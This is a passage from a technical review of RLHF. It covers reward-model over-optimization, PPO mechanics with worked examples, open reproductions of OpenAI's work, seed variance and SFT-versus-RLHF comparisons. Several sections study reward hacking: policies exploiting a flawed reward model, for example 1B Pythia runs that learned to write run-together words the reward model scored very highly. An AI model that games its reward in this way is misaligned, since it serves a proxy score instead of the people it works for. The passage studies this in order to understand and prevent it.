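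The rise and fall in quality as the reward model's score increases has replicated well, including with human judges. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing RLHF methods with simulated labellers, includes a comparison with 16 crowdworkers. For policies trained on the workers' preferences, human win rates rose with the reward model's score up to a point and then fell. This is the most direct check on Gao and colleagues' use of a model in place of human judges.

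A varied group of simulated labellers with added random errors reproduced the decline, but a single GPT-4 labeller did not. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent human labels cause some of the over-optimization by making the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be a necessary cause, though, because Gao and colleagues found over-optimization with gold labels that had no noise. A team that uses one very consistent automatic labeller could easily overestimate how long it can train before people start to like the outputs less.

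Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with public models. They used a 1.4B Pythia policy, proxies with up to 1.3B parameters and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. They call their reproduction qualitative, so it supports the shape of the curves but not the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between people.

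As a remedy, they trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The policy then received either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a deduction for disagreement among the models. Both methods eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging the scores alone did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the policy. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' view that the penalty acts like early stopping, but it suggests that even a small penalty is useful when the reward is more robust.

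Over-optimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

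Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, arguing that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. If $K$ is the smaller term, the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving further from the starting policy doesn't help, because the data can't identify better answers.

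They tested the data side of the rule with a 70B gold model and newer proxies from the Qwen3 family, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so this result hardly separates the two. Either way, returns diminish quickly, with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ growing by only 40% over this 500-fold range of comparisons. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing with real policy training and human labels.

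### Repeated rounds of RLHF

One obvious defence against over-optimization is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model before its errors do much damage. Anthropic did this about once a week in 2022. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance $d$, the final gold score is

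$$R = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln k)$$

which is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k$ higher than after a single round. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 5$, one round gives a gold score of 2.1 and four rounds give 4.2. Doubling the gain this way seems too good to be true, and it may be. The formula assumes that every retrained reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the distances covered in each round simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the rounds become very short, and they left the test to later work.

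Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining could make the reward model worse. The policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model. If it has found a type of bad answer that scores well, the new training data will contain many of them, and under some conditions retraining will reinforce the error. The next policy then exploits the same weakness further. They call this process alignment collapse.

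PPO doesn't account for the problem because it treats the reward model as fixed during each round. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty based on how an answer would shift the reward model's parameters in the next retraining. The penalty prevented collapse in small simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B. Their proofs assume that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which large neural networks generally don't have, so the evidence that such collapse occurs in real assistants is still limited.

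In the small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too limited to represent true quality. InstructGPT's reward model was small, but most of its comparisons came from SFT models, so errors had little opportunity to build up from one round to the next.

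## Can the reinforcement learning stage be rebuilt?

Researchers outside OpenAI have rebuilt the PPO stage of two OpenAI projects that preceded InstructGPT, the 2019 work on writing style and the 2020 work on Reddit summaries. Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face was the lead author of both reproductions. Their results mostly matched the originals, but some runs collapsed with settings that worked in other runs. Many of the details needed for the reproductions were in OpenAI's code rather than its papers.

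### One PPO update, step by step

PPO repeats a cycle of five steps. The settings here are from the 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues.

1. The policy writes answers to 512 prompts, and the program records how probable each token was.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score.
3. For each token, the program takes the log probability under the policy, subtracts the log probability under the SFT model, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. It subtracts the result from that token's reward. The answer's score goes to the last token.
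4. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The program compares these predictions with the actual rewards to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected.
5. The program makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far each can usefully move.

The limit in the last step is the clipping that PPO is known for. For each token, PPO maximises

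$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If $A$ is positive, the expression stops growing once $\rho$ reaches 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from raising the token's probability further. If $A$ is negative, the same happens at 0.8.

The 2024 team used a million answers, split into about 1,950 batches, and made four passes over each batch before sampling the next. Clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so many small steps can still add up to a large drift. The KL penalty discourages that drift.

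### The penalty on three tokens

In their 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues illustrate the penalty with the prompt "usually" and the answer ", he would". The table uses their numbers with a reward model score of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks.

| Token | Log probability, original model | Log probability, policy | Difference | Reward, penalty subtracted | Reward, as the post prints it |
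|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.305 | 0.495 |
| Total | | | 0.2610 | 0.361 | 0.439 |

The policy has become 1.9 times as likely to write "would" at this point, which subtracts 0.095 from the 0.4. The other two tokens have become less likely, which adds back small amounts. Overall, the answer has become about 1.3 times as likely, for a net deduction of 0.039 points.

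The post has the sign of the KL term wrong. It calls the term a penalty but adds $\beta$ times the difference to the reward, which would give the policy a reward of 0.439 for an answer that scored 0.4 and encourage it to drift further. InstructGPT and the 2024 paper both subtract the term. The mistake is probably only in the printed example, because the post's own program closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code, and a program that rewarded drift would be very unlikely to match them. But anyone who copied the example into a new program would have rewarded drift instead of penalizing it.

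The same three tokens show how advantages work. Write $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ for the value model's prediction just before it. The usual estimate is

$$A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

with $V$ and $A$ set to zero after the last token. The constant $\lambda$, here 0.95, controls how much later surprises count. Suppose the value model predicts 0.35 at every token. The last token's advantage is then 0.305 − 0.35 = −0.045, the middle one's is −0.037 and the first one's is 0.015. PPO will make "would" less likely, even though the whole answer earned slightly more than predicted (0.361 against 0.35). The KL penalty cut that token's reward from 0.4 to 0.305, which is less than the value model expected at that point.

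### The 2019 style experiments

The 2023 team wanted to match OpenAI's original program as closely as possible, so they first had to get it running. It depended on TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning library, and ran only on a machine with eight particular graphics cards. Only Amazon rented out such a machine, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team replaced it with similar public datasets.

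They then wrote a new version in PyTorch, the library most researchers now use. Its learning curves were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code on the two style tasks, cheerful and descriptive writing. Apart from the substitute data, this is a reproduction in the strict sense. It shows that the new program does the same thing as the old one, but it doesn't show whether people like what the policy writes.

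Summarisation went less well. Ziegler and colleagues had reported that their policy became a "smart copier", summarising mostly by copying whole sentences. In the 2023 team's attempt, the reward rose, but the summaries looked over-trained and the team could not recover the copying behaviour. A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at the quoted price, so they left summarisation out of the reproduction. The quoted price is for the machine that OpenAI's program needed, which suggests that the disappointing run used the original code with substitute data. If so, the run is weak evidence about whether the new version was faithful. The smart copier result is better described as not reproduced than as refuted.

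### Two optimizers with the same name

The 2023 team's most surprising finding was that a slight difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates, changed the early training with OpenAI's settings.

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by almost zero. The size estimate starts at zero, so Adam corrects it upwards in the early steps. PyTorch adds $\varepsilon$ after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before. For the same $\varepsilon$, the constant's effect in PyTorch is $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ times its effect in TensorFlow at step $t$, where $\beta_2$ is an Adam setting unrelated to the KL penalty. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this ratio is 0.03 at the first step and 0.8 after a thousand steps.

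This difference matters most for small gradients. With an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ and a gradient of the same size, PyTorch's first step is half the learning rate and TensorFlow's is 3% of it, so PyTorch moves the weight about 16 times as far.

The team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and fed them to each version of Adam. These are the results after the first two epochs of training:

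| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam, rewritten in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Largest fall in a token's probability | to 0.74 | to 0.40 | to 0.73 |

PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far, as measured by KL divergence. The rewritten version reproduced OpenAI's numbers almost exactly, which leaves little doubt about the cause. With the smallest GPT-2 model, the two versions reached similar final performance. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much larger spikes in KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one seed.

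OpenAI's 2019 program was meant to hold that figure near 6 by adjusting $\beta$ during training. But it limits each correction, so $\beta$ rises by only about 1% for every 500 answers, even when the figure is twice the target. At that rate, $\beta$ would take about 35,000 answers to double, which is too slow to stop an early spike.

Because of this difference, two teams could follow the same published settings and still train differently. It doesn't ruin every run, though. In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained in PyTorch with the same $\varepsilon$ and a low learning rate, and most of their policies turned out well.

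### The 2020 summarisation work

The second reproduction was of Stiennon and colleagues' study, the public work most similar to InstructGPT. The 2024 team started each Pythia policy from an SFT model and trained it against the reward models described earlier, again with four seeds per size. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage and also published the failures.

GPT-3.5 compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users, in random order to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Win rates rose with model size, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the time. People had preferred the summaries from OpenAI's original 1.3B policy to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. These figures can't show that the reproduction did better, because the models, their sizes and the judges all differ, but the trend with size did replicate. GPT-3.5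 is also an old and fairly weak judge by the standards of late 2026, and no one has reported having people re-judge these policies.

Two of the four 1B runs collapsed. Their KL divergence climbed to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The collapse did not show up in the total reward that PPO maximizes, which was higher for these two runs than for the others even after the KL penalty. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points. The 1B reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so it must have given this unreadable text extremely high scores to offset the penalty.

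This is over-optimization again, but here it depended on the seed. A team that did only one 1B run would have been as likely to report that the recipe works as that it produces gibberish. Four runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since two failures in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

### The details that mattered

Huang and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's training code for summarisation, so they inferred part of the PPO stage from the code for running the models, the 2019 program and the behaviour of OpenAI's 1.3B checkpoint. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained on a million answers but had only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues made "an educated guess" that the training had gone through the posts repeatedly.

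Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to stay off. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratio $\rho$ would then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty would partly measure noise.

Padding needs its own token, both to avoid misreading the reward model's score and to let the SFT model learn to end its responses. The training program ignores padding when it calculates the loss, so if the end-of-text token is also used for padding, the program ignores that token too and the SFT model never learns to produce it. The policy then often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

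The reward model can't meaningfully score an unfinished summary, which has no end-of-text token. The team let the policy write 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, because the released checkpoint always finishes its summaries in time. The 2019 program used a cruder rule that gave −1 to any text without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

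Giving unfinished answers a fixed score of −1 penalizes them only if finished answers usually score higher. In two examples that the 2024 team prints, summaries by the 1B SFT model score −3.4 and −4.0 under the 6.9B reward model, so an unfinished answer would have scored better. The trained policies did learn to stop, so the rule worked in practice, but a team with a differently scaled reward model should check that −1 is low enough before copying it.

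The value model started from the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT. It can therefore estimate summary quality reasonably well from the first batch, which should make the early advantages less noisy.

Reward whitening is optional. The 2019 program takes the per-token rewards in each batch, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and adds the mean back. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often, though the difference in win rate mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length.

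Whitening probably shortens the text because it gives extra tokens a negative reward, so the policy learns to stop sooner. For a 50-token answer with a score of 3 and no KL penalty, the average reward per token is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.42. After whitening, the last token's reward is 7.06, but the reward for each of the others falls from zero to −0.083.

Whitening is the only one of these five details that the team reports training both with and without. The case for the other four rests on how the algorithm works, and nobody knows how much each one contributed. The 2023 team informally tested another detail, dividing the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before calculating probabilities, as OpenAI's program does. Without this step, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse.

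### An earlier attempt with GPT-J

Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from soon after ChatGPT's release, tried to recreate the same summarisation results with trlX, a training library from the open-source group CarperAI. The policy was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The average reward rose during PPO, but the summaries' ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the human-written summaries, fell below those of the SFT model. OpenAI had seen the same fall, and word overlap is a poor measure of quality, so the lower scores aren't evidence of failure. But the tutorial gives no win rate from people or from an automatic judge, only some sample summaries for readers to compare.

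The tutorial's program also differs from the later reproduction in several ways. The value model starts from the SFT model. The end-of-text token doubles as padding, so the program reads the reward model's score one token early, at the last word. According to a comment in the code, only the last value contributes to the reward model's loss, but the code averages the loss over every token from the first point where the two summaries differ. These details don't necessarily prevent a policy from improving, but the tutorial shows only that the pipeline runs and the reward goes up, and the reward also went up in the two collapsed Pythia runs.

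### How much do repeated runs differ?

Newer studies of repeated runs disagree about how much the random seed matters. None of them uses a reward model trained on human preferences, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF.

The largest variation comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35B model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy on a 1,000-question test was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The usual error bar for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, would not have revealed this variation because it accounts only for the choice of questions.

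*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning runs. A program checked the answers in these runs, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

Other runs have been highly repeatable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) includes a test of a 3B Llama model with three seeds. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model. At each learning rate that caused a collapse, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch. At lower rates, all three trained stably for 500 steps, with nearly indistinguishable curves.

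*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical runs of an 8B model trained as an agent. Their scores differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, and most of the difference came from the evaluation rather than the training. This is plausible because a score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points even if the model is unchanged.

Seeds may matter most near the edge of instability, which would reconcile these findings. Far from that edge, runs would all succeed or all fail regardless of seed. The 1B Pythia runs, half of which collapsed, may have been close to it. Nobody has tested this explanation for RLHF, but it suggests that a team should try a slightly higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty before calling its settings reliable.

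### The same seed with different software

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same result, even on the same data. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, cite a user's report that, with the seed unchanged, reward curves diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, a popular program for generating text quickly. They also found that three widely used training libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, have different defaults for the clipping range and for averaging the loss over tokens, so two teams could both report using "GRPO with default settings" and run different algorithms. In another case, the training side of verl inserted an empty block of reasoning that the text generator hadn't produced, and six users independently reproduced the problem.

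Recent systems use one program, such as vLLM, to write the answers and another to update the policy, which creates a separate problem. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give the same token different probabilities. The difference is tiny on average, but for a few tokens it can reach 1.0 in log probability, a factor of 2.7. PPO's clipping threshold is a factor of 1.2, so for those tokens the rounding difference could easily be larger than a real update.

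*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With ordinary vLLM, a 30B model's training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the exact generator and everything else unchanged, the reward reached 0.753. In the first 10 steps of a GRPO test with a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using the exact generator.

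Researchers disagree about how to fix the mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that the usual corrections fix the bias in the gradient, but that the best weights for the training program still aren't necessarily the best for the program that serves users. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, rather than being a fixed numerical error, and proposes a learning-rate schedule to control it.

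Rebuilding the 2022 recipe with modern tools can introduce failures unrelated to the recipe. If a policy collapses, the cause may be the reward model, the settings or a rounding mismatch in the software. Running more seeds won't identify which one is responsible, because every seed on the same software has the same mismatch.

### How many runs does a claim need?

The answer depends on the size of the claimed difference $\Delta$ and on the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly

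$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each of the two methods. The first column of results uses Verma's standard deviation of 5 points. The second uses 1.5 points as an example of a steadier setup.

| Difference to detect | Runs per method, $\sigma$ = 5 | Runs per method, $\sigma$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 | 1 |
| 10 points | 4 | 1 |
| 5 points | 16 | 2 |
| 3 points | 44 | 4 |
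| 2 points | 99 | 9 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because a team needs several runs just to estimate $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method. But they estimated $\sigma$ from three runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. They would need 3 runs per method if $\sigma$ were at the low end of that interval and about 400 if it were at the high end.

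InstructGPT's 85% win rate is 35 points above an even split, so one run of each model is enough to detect the difference unless runs sometimes collapse. Four seeds per size, as in the 2024 reproduction, are enough to reliably detect differences of about 10 points if the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points. Detecting differences of two or three points between versions of PPO could take dozens of runs, which hardly anyone has paid for at any model size.

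A team claiming that its training is stable should report how many runs failed rather than an average score. If half the runs succeed and half produce gibberish, the average describes neither group. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten collapses, the team would need 29 successful runs in a row.

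## Does reinforcement learning add anything to supervised fine-tuning?

People usually prefer a model's answers after reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over a pretrained model. When both versions start from the same model, judges prefer the one with preference training roughly 55% to 63% of the time. Results on tests of knowledge and coding are much less consistent.

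Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers had a clear order of preference, with the PPO model first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into PPO made little difference to their preferences. Only the gain from SFT to PPO is evidence about reinforcement learning, and how much it means depends on how good the SFT model was.

### How strong was InstructGPT's SFT baseline?

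The team put reasonable effort into the supervised baseline. It tried seven learning rates for the two smaller models and five for the 175B one, and it also tuned the number of passes, settling on 16 even though validation loss was rising. It then picked checkpoints by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The baseline therefore benefited from preference data that a purely supervised project wouldn't have.

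The mix of prompts is a bigger problem for the comparison:

| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

The test prompts all came from customers. SFT training included demonstrations for very few customer prompts, while PPO training used 31,000 of them. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from the prompts rather than from reinforcement learning. An SFT model trained on a similar number of customer prompts would separate the two explanations, but Ouyang and colleagues don't describe one.

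The PPO policies also started from a separate model rather than the baseline. That model had made only two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This difference probably matters less, because the team found that PPO's results weren't very sensitive to the starting model.

### Public task collections and later instruction data

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether public data could replace their labellers' demonstrations. They used FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. They trained a separate copy of the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and chose the checkpoints with the highest reward model scores. The resulting models were about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on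 about one-seventieth as many examples.

The better-known win rates, 78% over FLAN and 79% over T0, are for InstructGPT after PPO, so they combine the effects of better demonstrations, human comparisons and reinforcement learning. Comparing the SFT model with FLAN and T0 is a fairer test of the data, and the SFT model's lead was smaller.

The researchers attribute this result to the public tasks being unlike what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Other test prompts could easily favour FLAN or T0.

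Later projects also found that a large amount of public data could not replace good data. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's team got notably better results when it set aside millions of third-party examples and used a smaller set of its own, which it stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. The team also noticed that data from different labelling companies could produce markedly different models.

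Fine-tuning on public data can give weak results even when the data are real conversations. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a preference dataset from Nvidia, trained Llama 3 70B on 56,000 conversations written by volunteers. The resulting model was weak compared with Meta's own instruction-tuned version, probably because the volunteers' answers varied in quality. Nvidia switched to a different set of 100,000 conversations before trying any reinforcement learning.

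### The case that SFT is enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for stopping after SFT. The researchers fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, 200 were written by the researchers themselves, and 50 came from an existing task collection. The prompts varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

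Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases.

The experiment also replicated one of InstructGPT's odder findings about SFT. As training continued, LIMA got worse at predicting unseen answers but wrote better ones, as scored by GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose their checkpoint by hand, between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data. Training a 7B model on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

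LIMA is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small, careful dataset can work well. It is weak evidence about RLHF, because all the RLHF-trained models it was compared with started from pretrained models other than LLaMA. LIMA could have beaten Davinci003 because LLaMA was a better starting point. Zhou and colleagues also didn't try RLHF on LIMA, so their experiment can't show whether it would have improved the model.

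"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain its results. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use when responding to people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2's chat model with its pretrained version token by token. For each token in the chat model's answer, they gave the pretrained model the prompt and the answer up to that point, then checked where it ranked the chat model's token. Across 1,000 prompts, the token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Two models trained with SFT but no reinforcement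 learning differed from their pretrained versions about as little.

This evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. The method has the pretrained model predict each token from the chat model's preceding text, so early differences can't accumulate. If the matches were independent, a 77.7% match rate would give the pretrained model only a 0.6% chance of producing the same 20 tokens in a row on its own. A single early token can also determine whether the model helps or refuses.

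The more direct test used no further training. Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a general instruction and as few as three fixed examples of well-written answers. On their 1,000-prompt evaluation, which scored six qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, the prompted models matched or beat the SFT-trained Mistral 7B and the RLHF-trained Llama 2 70B. InstructGPT had beaten a model with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, but Lin and colleagues wrote their examples specifically to imitate the structure and tone that people like in ChatGPT's answers.

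### What the tests of style missed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives a good reason to distrust some of this evidence. The researchers trained models of up to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, this training lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 17% to 10% and the 13B model's from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

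The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. Training on 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test raised accuracy to 22% and 27%, so fine-tuning could improve a narrow skill when the data covered it.

Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's knowledge, but their results undermine the use of crowdworkers' preferences to show that a lightly tuned model is as good as a leading assistant. RLHF has the same weakness because its reward model learns from similar preferences. The experiment didn't include an RLHF model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have fixed the factual errors.

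Later studies tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of the task being tested, either school maths or multi-step reasoning questions. The task examples worked far better. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave pretrained models only the superficial part of what their aligned versions had learned. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the models still trailed their aligned versions on maths and TruthfulQA.

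The dispute is partly about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a definition based on the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. In tests with the newer SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B models, the pretrained versions could already reach strong performance, but the fully trained versions needed much shorter programs. Under this definition, a model can need a lot of fine-tuning data even if it already had the ability after pretraining.

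Even if a pretrained model already has an ability, reinforcement learning may bring it out more easily than demonstrations do. The only way to find out is to compare the two methods on the same model.

### The same model with and without RLHF

*AlpacaFarm* has the cleanest public comparison judged by humans. It trained LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, collected preferences on another 10,000 instructions and ran PPO on 20,000 more. Crowdworkers then compared each model's outputs with Davinci003's on 805 instructions. The simulated judges were a pool of prompted language models, and the models in the simulated column were trained on simulated preferences.

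| Training of LLaMA 7B | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| SFT on answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| No further training, but the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% | 45.0% |
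| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

With human judges, SFT accounted for 38 of the 49 points gained and PPO for the other 11. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so random variation in which instructions were chosen can't easily explain PPO's gain. However, that gain comes from one training run.

This experiment also addresses the problem with InstructGPT's prompts, because all the instructions came from one dataset and the 52,000 examples included demonstrations for the same instructions that PPO used. PPO improved the model, but extra demonstrations didn't. However, an OpenAI model had written the demonstrations, so even a perfect imitator might have won only about half its comparisons with Davinci003. Better demonstrations could have narrowed the gap between supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

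PPO also more than doubled the length of the answers, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer ones, so length probably explains some of the gain. The quality of the preferences also mattered. When the researchers ran PPO on deliberately noisy simulated preferences, human judges gave the result a 43% win rate, no better than SFT.

OpenAssistant, the volunteer project whose conversations Nvidia's team later tried, got more mixed results when it trained LLaMA 30B with SFT and then PPO. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), the model's automatic chat rating rose from 979 after SFT to 1,068 after PPO, on the Elo scale used in chess. Its average on general language tests barely changed, from 68.0 to 68.5, and its coding score fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

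The researchers acknowledged that their gains were less uniform than InstructGPT's. They suggested this may have been because their reward model was trained on rankings of answers that people wrote, while InstructGPT's was trained on rankings of the model's own answers. A reward model trained on human writing may have no examples of the policy's mistakes. To test this explanation, they planned to collect rankings of their SFT model's answers.

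*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports a steadier improvement on a Chinese benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO raised the overall score at both model sizes tested, though scores fell slightly in some of the eight categories at each size. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a way to reduce human labelling. As a baseline, the researchers trained models on fully human-labelled preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with SFT models.

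| Study | Model or data | Judge | SFT | With preference training | Preferred over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | LLaMA 7B | Crowdworkers | 44.3% | 55.1% | About 61% |
| *OpenAssistant Conversations* | LLaMA 30B | Automatic rating | 979 | 1,068 | About 63% |
| *ChatGLM-RLHF* | 6B | GPT-4 | 4.58 | 4.90 | – |
| *ChatGLM-RLHF* | 32B | GPT-4 | 6.37 | 6.75 | – |
| *RLTHF* | Anthropic's dialogues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 55.7% |
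| *RLTHF* | Reddit summaries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 60.2% |

The first two figures in the last column are estimates. The 63% comes from the standard Elo formula. The 61% comes from each model's win rate $p$ against Davinci003. Expressed as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the win rates are −0.23 for SFT and 0.20 for PPO. Applying the $\sigma$ function from the reward model's loss to the difference, 0.43, gives 61%. This calculation assumes that preferences between models follow that formula, which is only roughly true.

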